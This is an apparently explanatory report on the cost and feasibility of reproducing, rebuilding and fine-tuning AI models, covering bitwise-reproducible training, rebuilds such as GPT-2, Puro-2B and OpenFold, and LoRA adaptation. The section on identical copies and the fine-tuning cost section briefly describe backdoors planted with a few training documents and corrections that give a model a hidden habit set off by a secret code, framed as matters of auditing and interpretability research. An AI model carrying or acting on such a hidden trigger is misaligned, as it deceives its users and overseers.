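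### How far apart the models end up

Tiny discrepancies matter because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes a direct test. The researchers trained two networks with identical settings, except that they changed one weight in the first layer of the second network by a single bit, the smallest possible amount. The resulting change in the final loss was about 18 million times as large as the change in the weight. For a weight near 0.01, the smallest possible change is about a billionth, so the loss would move by roughly 0.02. Rounding, seeds and data order all have similar effects, because any of them can alter some weight slightly and the instability of training then amplifies the difference.

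*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also kept the training noise fixed and changed only the starting weights. It describes training as highly sensitive to this change and argues that its results give a lower limit for ordinary training, which adds noise of its own.

Two runs can therefore finish with very different weights and still produce about equally good models. *PolyPythias* (2025), the largest set of repeated runs among these studies, covers fifty small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data. Training progressed very consistently across seeds and sizes, although a few runs were outliers.

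Researchers have also repeated all or part of a training run to check how much to trust their own results. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports that second runs of several models, with the same seed and settings, gave results within 0.0029 of the originals but not identical to them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights whose last 10% of pretraining was run three times, each time with different text. The average scores on ten tests were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, but the scores on one test of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. The three models shared most of their training, so the spread would probably be wider between runs that started from scratch.

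Models with the same average score can also answer particular questions differently. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that a retrained model gets some examples wrong that its predecessor got right. A company whose product relied on those answers would notice the change even if the overall score stayed the same.

A functional reproduction is a rebuilt model that performs about as well as the original but doesn't have identical weights. The studies suggest this is a realistic goal for anyone who has the whole recipe, at least for small models. The evidence for large models is weak because hardly anyone can afford to repeat their training. Olmo 3 32B has 78 times as many weights as the largest model in *PolyPythias*.

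### A run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026 Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised AI, released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open-1B* how they made every step of the model's pretraining bitwise reproducible on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors.

The RepOps library carries out each calculation in one fixed order on every machine. It multiplies and adds separately instead of using the fused multiply-add instruction. It treats extremely small numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so and other GPUs can do the same. Its random-number generator calculates each number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so dividing the work differently doesn't change the numbers. Its developers also fixed the order in which the GPUs combine their results at the end of each step.

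The training program arranges the data into one long stream of text, which depends only on the seed and the list of files, and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. A cluster with more GPUs divides the same windows among more machines. Someone with a single computer can generate the same stream and process the windows one after another.

At each step the program calculated a hash of the training state, a short string of characters that would almost certainly have been different if a single bit of the state had been different. An auditor uses one machine to do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adds up their results in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares hashes. Gensyn released the dataset, the training code, the auditing tool and a copy of the training state every 100 steps.

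Pretraining took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, including 27.8 days of active training, and would cost about $68,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Donaghy and colleagues also built the same model in PyTorch, the usual software for such work. PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast on six machines with eight GPUs each and 6.8 times as fast on one machine. The slow network between the six machines slowed PyTorch more than the other software, so the gap would probably be larger on a cluster with a faster network.

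These ratios exclude hashing, which added about six seconds to a typical step of 28 seconds. With hashing on, as in the actual run, Open-1B processed 169,400 tokens per second and PyTorch 1,136,000, a ratio of 6.7. At PyTorch's speed, the run would have taken about four days and cost less than $10,000. If Olmo 3 32B's 56-day run had taken 5.2 times as long, it would have lasted more than nine months and cost about $14 million.

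Gensyn did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers because the reproducible 16-bit version was even slower. This made the model's loss drift from that of the PyTorch version, and the gap was about 0.2 after 400 billion tokens. A faulty routine in the new code also returned zero where it should have calculated a correction, which made training gradually less stable until the engineers found the error.

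Open-1B is weak for its size, averaging 50.1 on a set of ten tests against 61.5 for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 1B. It was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what OLMo 2 1B used. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the smaller number of tokens to the cost of reproducibility and a limited budget.

Nobody can easily check the whole run alone. At the speeds Gensyn reports, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for all 80,957. Gensyn therefore wants many people to check a few steps each. But if a dishonest developer falsified just one step by swapping in weights trained some other way, volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have only about a 1.2% chance of finding it. They would be much more likely to catch a developer who added undisclosed data throughout the run.

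RepOps is also proprietary, so an auditor who doesn't trust Gensyn still has to check the run with Gensyn's library, whereas Debian's users can rebuild packages with open-source compilers. The evidence that the method works is incomplete too. Donaghy and colleagues restarted the run six times from saved copies and confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes. But *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gensyn claims the method works with any number of devices without reporting a replay on a different number of devices.

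### Making identical arithmetic cheaper

Developers had reasons to want repeatable training before anyone proposed public audits. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, describes bugs and hardware faults that silently corrupt a training run and show up only much later. Engineers often look for them by comparing the run's loss with another run's, but ordinary noise can hide the fault. If correct runs match bit for bit, the first mismatch points to the source of the fault.

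That kind of debugging usually requires determinism, meaning that the same machine with the same software gives the same result each time. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes bitwise determinism, which reduces speed, from fixing the seeds, which has little effect on speed. vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists the settings for repeating a small reinforcement-learning run exactly, including replacing one piece of attention software and fixing how GPUs combine their results.

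DeepSeek has done this for a much larger system, DeepSeek-V4, whose training software is deterministic from end to end, according to Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own because Nvidia's chooses routines by undisclosed rules. Each GPU unit now keeps a separate total, and the GPU adds these in a fixed order. Previously, the units added to a shared total in whatever order they finished. DeepSeek's multiplication reportedly matches or beats a standard fast method in most of the cases that matter. But DeepSeek doesn't release its training data, so outsiders can't repeat the run.

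Fixing the order of addition has often reduced speed by up to 20%. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler for GPU code so that it always adds in a balanced tree, adding neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This order allows as much parallel work as any other, and some routines ran faster than before.

Cooper and colleagues studied running models rather than training them. They used the GPUs' ordinary fused multiply-add instruction instead of the tensor cores. That instruction follows a published standard, so it gave bit-identical results on every GPU generation they tested. Their system is faster than the previous fix for differences between GPUs, but it covers only the linear layers, where most of the arithmetic takes place.

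Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference. Many GPUs can now train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that their products are whole multiples of a small common unit. A 32-bit number can hold a total of these products exactly as long as it stays below 16,777,216 units. CertiSum checks, with little computation, whether a sum is sure to stay below this limit. If the check fails, it recalculates the sum by a slower exact method, and for some operations, including attention, it uses exact methods from the start. In a sample of training on web text, 99.2% of the matrix results were small enough to be safe.

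The team trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the losses, weights and other training state were identical. On AMD's GPUs, the results also stayed the same when the team changed the number of GPUs partway through training. With ordinary 4-bit software, losses typically differed by about 1% between the two makes of GPU, and by as much as 20% at one step.

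| System | What it keeps identical | Cost in speed | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core (Nvidia), as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same setup | 2% slower | Training |
| Yang and colleagues | The order of addition within a routine | 19 of 27 routines within 10% of the usual speed | Single routines on Nvidia GPUs |
| Cooper and colleagues | Linear layers on three generations of Nvidia GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the previous fix | Running models |
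| Open-1B | Every pretraining step on Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than PyTorch | 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs |
| CertiSum | Training on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and on different numbers of GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% slower than ordinary 4-bit training on larger inputs | 200 steps on up to 4 GPUs |

CertiSum seems to add much less overhead than Open-1B's approach, and it was up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. But the test lasted only 200 steps, and the overhead depends on the data. Steps took 16% to 22% longer when the team trained on computer code instead of web text. Nobody has yet shown that the overhead would stay low in a run of several weeks on a thousand GPUs.

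### When an identical copy matters

Donaghy and colleagues write that someone who follows an open recipe exactly will still get slightly different weights. This fairly describes models such as Olmo and Apertus, whose developers didn't fix the order of every addition, so a rebuilder would have no exact order to follow. Even keeping the old software might not be enough. Yang and colleagues explain that a GPU's driver sometimes does the last stage of compiling, and a driver update can change the result.

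A model can be rebuilt identically, because each source of divergence has a known remedy, and Open-1B combines the remedies in a complete pretraining run. That run was small, though. Olmo 3 32B's pretraining was more than 250 times as large, measured by weights multiplied by tokens. Developers also have to choose reproducible arithmetic before training starts, since they can't add it afterward.

Getting identical weights matters most when someone suspects the developer of using undisclosed data. If an auditor retrains an open model in the ordinary way and gets different weights, the cause could be rounding alone or a few extra documents that the developer never mentioned. Comparing test scores wouldn't help much, because a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, can score normally on everything else. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few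 documents can be enough to plant one. Other methods of checking a training run give only probabilistic evidence and might miss a handful of documents. An exact match at every step would rule out undisclosed documents, but it wouldn't show that the published data is harmless. Levsen describes the same limit for programs.

If a rebuilt Python package differs from the original only in, for example, the order of its contents, a tool can show that the difference is harmless and accept the rebuild. Researchers have no comparable way to show that two sets of weights trained from the same recipe will always behave alike when nearly every number differs.

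For many other purposes, a functional reproduction is enough. A university that wants a model to study, or a company that wants a version of Olmo 3 trained on more text in its own language, can do without the original's exact weights if the new model is about as good, and the seed studies suggest that it probably would be.

Making every calculation bitwise reproducible isn't enough by itself to isolate the effect of changing a recipe. A programmer who edits one line of a reproducible program and rebuilds it knows that any difference in the new file came from the edit. But if a developer removes one source of text from a model's training data, the model will differ partly because the text is gone and partly because any change at all alters the course of training.

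The usual solution is to repeat both versions with several seeds. Research on pre-pretraining, which means training a model briefly on artificial sequences before real text, shows why this can be necessary. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that when identical setups were run three times on models with 154 million weights, the technique helped in one run and hurt in another for some setups. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports steadier results for one kind of model with 3 billion weights, where the main benefit appeared with all three seeds. But the researchers repeated only that one configuration, because their experiments at that size had already used about 1.07 trillion tokens. Three seeds for each of two versions of Olmo 3 32B would take six complete runs and cost about $16.5 million.

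## Independent rebuilds of published models

Most people who rebuild a published model aim for a functional reproduction, which they judge by a chosen set of tests. Hardly anyone tries to recover the exact weights. The groups that publish their costs have mostly rebuilt old or small models. The best documented of these is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### GPT-2, seven years on

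Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has rebuilt GPT-2 more than once. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) estimates that training the largest version of the original, with 1.5 billion weights, cost about $43,000. He bases this on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

Karpathy's 2024 rebuild of GPT-2 took 24 hours on one machine with eight H100s and cost $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. In January 2026 his nanochat project did it in 3.04 hours on the same kind of machine, for about $73. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Karpathy's conclusion that the cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year.

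The January model scored 0.2585 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and GPT-2 scored 0.2565. Karpathy trained his model on different text, with a different architecture and a different rule for updating the weights, so the $73 paid for a model about as capable as GPT-2 on those tests, but one that doesn't reproduce OpenAI's recipe.

Other people can submit faster versions. The project page, *nanochat*, lists a run of 2.02 hours from 4 March 2026, which would cost about $48. The time fell from 2.76 hours, mostly because of a switch to a different dataset. Ten days later the record fell to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives the same time and a CORE score of 0.2626. At $24 an hour for the machine, that run costs about $40.

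Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for the fall in cost, without saying how much each contributed. Two bloggers have tried to separate these contributions. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* covers the period up to the $672 rebuild in 2024, while Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) covers the whole fall to $73.

| Cause | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 |
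|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | about 10 times | 6 times |
| Better data, or better use of it | about 3 times | 8 times |
| Software that uses the chips more fully | about 2.25 times | 2.5 times |
| Better learning algorithms | not separated | 5 times |

Both estimates are rough. Byrnes presents his numbers as one plausible split that multiplies to 600, and says he has no experience training language models. Gundlach's software figure is what remained after he divided out the other two causes, and he thinks the prices and training details behind it could be wrong by a factor of four.

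Gundlach and Byrnes also seem to disagree about hardware, since Gundlach finds a larger gain over a shorter period. Most of the difference probably comes from how he measured chip speed. He compares 420 trillion operations per second for a TPU v3 using 16-bit numbers with 1,979 trillion for an H100 using 8-bit numbers. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers. Comparing both chips at 16 bits gives a gain of about 5.5 times, close to Byrnes's 6, and would raise Gundlach's software factor to about 4.

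Part of the saving on data came from correcting an early inefficiency, which can be done only once. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, for roughly 100 billion tokens in all. Karpathy's 2024 rebuild used each passage once and matched GPT-2 on one common-sense test with fewer than 30 billion tokens.

### What a cheap run leaves out

Much of nanochat's speed comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a much smaller model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

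METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it 3 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times as fast. Most of the early records therefore came from catching up with already published research.

At $24 an hour, the 1.43-minute run costs 57 cents. In a later study, METR (July 2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At a saving of 1% per run, it would take more than 400,000 runs to recover that cost. People who use the finished code get this work for free, but discovering the same tricks alone would cost far more than the run.

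### Puro-2B

GPT-2 had been out for seven years when nanochat beat it. In August 2026, *Puro-2B*, from a team at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory in China, targeted two newer small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. Alibaba has never published the training data for either, so the team wrote its own recipe and measured success by the average score on 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge.

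The team used Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, and set itself a budget of $5,090. Training began on 24 cards and moved to 96 for the second phase.

| Model | Tokens | Time | Computing cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, cheaper version | 919 billion | 14 days | $4,400 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, best version | 1.4 trillion | 17.6 days | $6,900 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | | | $84,000 (estimate) | 55.1 |
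| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | | $217,000 (estimate) | 60.7 |

The cheaper version stayed within budget and beat the target by only 0.4 points, but it did worse than Qwen2-1.5B at programming. The best version went over budget and still scored about three points below Qwen2.5-1.5B. By then Alibaba had also released Qwen3-1.7B, a later model of similar size that averages 65.3 on the same tests.

The low cost depends on how the team priced its cards. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the use of gaming cards in data centres, so there is no widely available rental market for the RTX 5090. The team instead spread the purchase price and electricity over five years, which came to 31 cents per GPU-hour, compared with the $3.25 it assumed for an H100. An eight-card RTX 5090 server costs $1,763 a month, or about $106,000 over the five years, and the second phase used twelve of them. Yanfu Investments supplied GPU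 time for the project. A group without such a backer would need to commit more than $1 million to get the same rate on twelve servers, and keep them busy for five years.

The estimates for the Qwen models are less certain and probably too low. The team assumed that Alibaba's GPUs reached 70% of their peak speed. If they had reached 30%, the Allen Institute's average when pretraining Olmo 3, Qwen2-1.5B would have cost nearly $200,000.

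The $4,400 and $6,900 also cover only the two production phases, not data preparation, small trial models, failed runs, post-training, evaluation or staff. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took more than four times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. If the ratio was similar for Puro-2B, computing for the whole project would have cost about $38,000, which is still small by the standards of the field.

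The team released its weights, data and code, including ten versions of the model, so other groups can continue from the finished model. It also measured the savings from each of its main choices. Gaming cards gave about 2.7 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's H200, and 8-bit arithmetic gave a 1.34-fold gain after allowing for a slight loss of quality. A new update rule for the weights saved about 16% of the computation. The team warns against multiplying these gains together, because it measured each against a different baseline.

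### AlphaFold 2

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind published the weights and the code for running the model, but not the training code or all of the training data. As a result, outsiders could use AlphaFold 2 but couldn't retrain it for a related task. DeepMind retrained it on groups of proteins that bind together to produce AlphaFold-Multimer, which was then the best model for predicting the shapes of such groups.

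In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the missing parts of AlphaFold 2 from DeepMind's published description. They wrote new training code and reassembled the data, using newer versions of some databases. AlphaFold 2 had learned partly from its own predictions, so they ran DeepMind's released model on about 270,000 sets of related proteins and added the predicted shapes to about 132,000 measured in laboratories. The rebuild therefore relied on the original model's weights for part of its training data.

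Training OpenFold took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 47 days on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At $1.29 per GPU-hour, the rate that *Puro-2B* uses for this chip, this would cost about $65,000. OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2 on nearly 200 recently measured proteins and on 90 targets from an international prediction contest. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy after only 1,500 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,000. Researchers can therefore stop training early when they compare many variants of the model, as Ahdritz and colleagues did to test how well it learned from much smaller sets of proteins.

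Training costs also affected maintenance of the rebuild. Because of an error in the data-loading code, only about a quarter of the training samples in the first and longest phase came with templates, which are example structures of similar proteins. The team found the error partway through training and fixed it for the later phases, but repeating the first phase would have cost too much. OpenFold's overall accuracy was not reduced, but it does worse than AlphaFold 2 on some tasks that depend on templates. The team also learned from another group that its method of limiting the size of corrections to the weights was slightly inferior, and it did not redo the training to change this either. In ordinary software, a programmer who found either mistake would fix it and rebuild the program.

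Despite these faults, other projects built on the trainable version. Ahdritz and colleagues name ESMFold, which replaces the lists of related proteins with a protein language model, and FastFold, which speeds up training. Nvidia later cut the training time to 12.4 hours on 1,056 H100s, or 10 hours on 2,080, though the larger setup used nearly 60% more GPU-hours.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not release its weights or recipe, so other companies knew the approach worked but had to find out how for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several of them followed with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training computation.

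The best-known rebuild is DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the reasoning stage. Even if R1 did use a tenth of o1's compute, it was not cheap by academic standards. At the range of chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, a run of that size costs between $5 million and $22 million.

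R1 was also more a rival product than a rebuild, and it came without its training data. In late 2025 the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that filled much of that gap with a published recipe and data for every training stage, including reinforcement learning. Others could redo the reinforcement learning stage alone for about $250,000.

Fine-tuning an existing model on answers written by R1 is a much cheaper way to get a model that reasons. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens can be enough, which is less than half a percent of the text in Puro-2B's cheaper run. A model made this way is hard to count as an independent rebuild, because it needs a base model and a reasoning model that other people built.

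### Rerunning an open recipe

OpenFold's makers had to reconstruct what DeepMind did not release. Fully open releases are supposed to make such reconstruction unnecessary. The Olmo 3 release includes the data, code, final weights and weights saved during training. *Puro-2B* classes the OLMo series as "open-recipe", along with SmolLM3, YuLan-Mini, Instella and Marin, an open project that develops language models in public. It defines open-recipe projects as those that release their training code, settings, saved weights and a data mixture that others can reconstruct.

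Rerunning one of these recipes would be the closest thing in AI to rebuilding a program from source. *Puro-2B* estimates what that would cost for several small models and evaluates them all on the same 15 tests.

| Model | Cost of repeating pretraining once | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | $719,000 | 65.9 |
| OLMoE | $200,000 | 48.7 |
| Instella-3B | $100,000 | 55.2 |
| YuLan-Mini | $48,000 | 58.8 |
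| Puro-2B | $6,900 | 57.8 |

A university laboratory that spent $719,000 rebuilding SmolLM3 would end up with roughly the model it could have downloaded for free. A laboratory might do this to check the original developers' claims, but for most groups it makes more sense to reuse the parts they need. The Puro-2B team, for example, took the model's architecture from Qwen3, its training software from Nvidia, its scheme for 8-bit arithmetic largely from DeepSeek and most of its text from public datasets.

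None of the rebuilds described here reran another group's fully open recipe from start to finish. OpenFold came closest, but it was built from a written description. Software users also mostly reuse code without rebuilding everything it depends on, but a few volunteers with ordinary servers can rebuild a whole Linux distribution to check it for everyone. Rebuilding the five models in the table would cost more than $1 million, even though all of them are small.

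### Data, settings and skill

Besides cost, a developer who wants to publish training data may face a legal obstacle, because the right to train on a text doesn't always include the right to distribute copies of it. The Puro-2B team chose public datasets whose terms allow this kind of use, and it released its own work under a permissive licence. But the datasets keep their original licences, and the team warns that some of them may not be permissive. Anyone who wanted to sell a rebuilt model would have to check each one.

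A developer who can't share a model's training text can publish a list of where it came from, but web pages change and disappear. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links that Reddit users had posted, and someone who followed the same links today would get a different collection. Software has a milder version of this problem. For example, researchers could no longer rebuild some old Android apps.

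The Puro-2B team fixed the version of every dataset, the rules for keeping or dropping documents, the mixture proportions and the random seeds, and wrote the resulting data to files before training began. Anyone with the same datasets can reconstruct the same files. This works only as long as somebody hosts the datasets, though the team has also published some of the processed data.

Written descriptions also leave things out. Ahdritz and colleagues started with the same protein database as DeepMind and followed its filtering procedure, but got 270,262 sets of related proteins instead of the 355,993 DeepMind reported. They suspect an ambiguous description of the first filtering step explains the difference. Outsiders also don't know how many passes GPT-2 made over its training text. Gundlach assumes ten but thinks the true number could be three times larger or smaller, which makes the original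 model a poor baseline for measuring progress.

Rebuilders can't always tell whether they caused a problem. In a fraction of OpenFold's training runs, accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps and then suddenly recovered. Ahdritz and colleagues couldn't determine whether their code had a bug or whether AlphaFold 2's method behaves this way. They later found a small change to the training procedure that removed the problem and made training about 30% faster.

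Rebuilding a model can also take engineering skills that few laboratories have. Nvidia disables direct communication between its gaming cards, so data has to pass through the server's main memory. The Puro-2B team used a modified driver to get around this, which raised the speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. A second modification more than doubled the speed of exchanges across three servers. The team's report omits the details of the second modification because of Nvidia's licence terms, but the same recipe still runs, more slowly, with the standard driver.

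AI agents may lower this barrier. METR found that four of the 77 speedrun records credited an agent alongside a person. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, which human contributors had missed for months. METR also lists "autoresearch", the name attached to nanochat's two latest records, among its examples of agents improving research code. In the July study, METR preliminarily estimated that agents were better value than human researchers on the speedrun only for budgets up to about $3,000. The agents used for that estimate are at least several months old.

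### Pooling computers over the internet

Groups that can't afford a cluster could try to train a model together on machines they already own. The difficulty is communication between the machines. In ordinary training, each GPU processes different text, and after each step the GPUs combine their corrections so that they all hold the same weights, which requires sending about one number per weight.

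Puro-2B has about 2 billion weights, so at two bytes each, an exchange between servers involves roughly 4 gigabytes. In the first phase, the three servers could do this in about a fifth of a second over their fast network, and a whole training step took about 13 seconds. If the servers had been in three different cities, with connections of 100 megabits per second, each exchange would have taken more than five minutes, and training would have been about 25 times slower.

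The usual remedy is to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps, and then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. In the Puro-2B example, the servers would train for about 21 minutes and then spend five minutes exchanging changes, which slows the run by only about a quarter. Participants can also shrink the messages by sending fewer digits of each number or only the largest changes. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so a pooled run may need more steps to reach the same quality.

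Larger models make this harder. Sending the 32 billion weights of a model like Olmo 3 32B would take about an hour and a half on the same connection. The weights alone would take up 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so one card could not hold a copy. Participants could each hold a few layers instead, but then they would have to send intermediate results over the internet at every step.

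Strangers training a model together must also handle participants who drop out or send false results. Exactly reproducible arithmetic, like Open-1B's, would let participants check one another's work but would make training much slower.

Even without these problems, a pool's computing power limits what it can do. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's peak speed. Ten thousand owners running their cards day and night could supply the computation for Olmo 3 32B in about 27 days. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which the same owners would need about 13 years to supply. A million owners would need about seven weeks for Grok 4.

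### How far the published rebuilds generalise

People tend to publish rebuilds that worked. METR makes this point about the speedrun, whose public history includes every idea that set a record but none of the failed attempts behind it. The same is probably true of whole models, since a group that spent $50,000 and ended up well short of its target would have little reason to write a report. Ahdritz and colleagues did describe their errors and stalled runs, and Karpathy lists ideas that didn't help, but both projects succeeded. The published costs are therefore better evidence of what a skilled team can achieve than of what the next team should expect to pay.

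The models being rebuilt are also small. Nanochat's GPT-2 run uses about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Puro-2B's best version used about 1.7 × 10²² by the usual rule of thumb. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 30,000 times the Puro-2B figure and more than 12 million times the nanochat figure. Karpathy found that a setting he had tuned on a smaller version of his model was wrong for the larger one, and he advises checking everything at the intended size.

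Still, some lessons from small runs have carried over to larger ones. Two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, were trained with Muon, a rule for updating weights that began in the speedrun, and Puro-2B was trained with a variant of it. Gundlach also found that the speedrun's improvements helped a model with 1.5 billion weights almost as much as one with 124 million.

GPT-2's falling price is a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding a current model, because the largest training runs have become about 3.5 times more expensive each year, while the cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If Grok 4's estimated training cost of $490 million fell at GPT-2's rate, a run of equal quality would still cost about $50,000 in 2035, ten years after the original. The cost could easily fall more slowly, because GPT-2's developers had left some large and simple savings for others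 to find.

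## Changing a released model without retraining it

Most people who want a different model download weights that somebody else has paid to train and adjust them, which can cost less than compiling Linux. Few attempt a rebuild like OpenFold or Puro-2B. Being able to adjust released weights is the strongest reply to the argument that the cost of training stops outsiders from changing models. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, an economic study of why companies release models, Habibi (2025) argues that the cost of pretraining limits how many organisations can contribute new base models, but fine-tuning costs a fraction as much, so a more varied group contributes fine-tuned models, datasets and training methods. Habibi also found that researchers who study language models became more active after Meta released its LLaMA model.

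The reply holds for many of the changes people want to make, but is weaker when someone needs to remove something from a model or keep a modified version up to date.

### Learning a small correction

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Habibi gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a typical amount of training data. With the usual update rules, training needs about four times as much memory as the weights alone, because the program must also hold the current correction for each weight and two running averages of past corrections. The result is a complete new copy of the model. For a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each, that means another 16 gigabytes to store and send.

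Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. A network's weights come in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA calculates

W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a table the same size as W, but training only has to find 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

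The correction is less flexible than full fine-tuning. Each of its rows must be a mixture of the same 16 rows of A, so it can't change each weight independently. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections, but at rank 2,048 the two small matrices contain as many numbers as W, so the method no longer reduces the number of values to train. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original.

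A user can keep the correction, called an adapter, in a separate file and add its effect each time the model runs. For the 8-billion-weight model, a rank-16 adapter would take up roughly 125 megabytes. Alternatively, the user can merge the adapter into the model by calculating W + BA once and storing the result in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original but takes up as much space.

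### From a fifth of a cent to millions of dollars

Some corrections cost less to train than the 6-cent build of Linux. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 40,000 corrections to test whether models can describe how they have been altered. Some gave a model a hidden habit, such as mentioning the NBA whenever the user's message began with a secret code. Each of these used 270 questions and answers and took 11 to 42 seconds to train on one H100. At $2 an hour, that is 0.6 to 2.4 cents for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Others taught a model about one invented news event from 100 short stories and cost about 0.2 cents each.

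The prices are so low partly because Goel and colleagues trained 8 or 16 corrections at once on each GPU, sharing one copy of the base model. The prices also exclude the cost of the training examples, which are news stories the team paid OpenAI about $120 to generate with one of its models. That is about 1.4 cents per event, or seven times the cost of training. The team had to pay for the examples only once, though, because they can be reused for other base models.

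Larger changes cost much more:

| Change | Approximate cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Teach a 4-billion-weight model one invented news event (Goel and colleagues) | 0.2 cents |
| Give an 8-billion-weight model one hidden habit (Goel and colleagues) | 2.4 cents |
| Fully fine-tune a 32-billion-weight model on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers | $1,700 |
| Repeat Olmo 3 32B's reinforcement learning | $250,000 |
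| Repeat all of Olmo 3 32B's post-training | $440,000 |
| Repeat Olmo 3 32B's entire training | $2.75 million |

The $1,700 estimate is based on Epoch AI's figure of 4 billion tokens, and assumes six operations per weight per token and GPUs running at 25% of their peak speed.

A post-training project can cost more than the table suggests, because the Olmo 3 figures mostly cover carrying out a recipe, not finding one. The final preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs for the 32-billion-weight reasoning model cost about $193,000. Across the Olmo 3 family, experiments used more than 90% of the GPU-hours in both stages. If the same was true of this model, a group that had to find its own recipe would spend about $2 million or more on the two stages, close to the price of retraining the model with an existing recipe.

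Fine-tuning also takes skill. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that many users want to fine-tune but struggle. For example, they ask how to teach a Llama model Korean or make a model read handwriting. Most of these discussions concern smaller models, which need less hardware, but users still run into incompatible software and disappointing results.

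Some changes need no further training. If one group has fine-tuned a base model for mathematics and another has fine-tuned the same base model for Korean, a third can try to combine their work:

merged weights = W + (W₁ − W) + (W₂ − W)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two groups' weights. The calculation takes little computing, but the two differences can interfere with each other, so someone has to test whether the merged model kept both skills.

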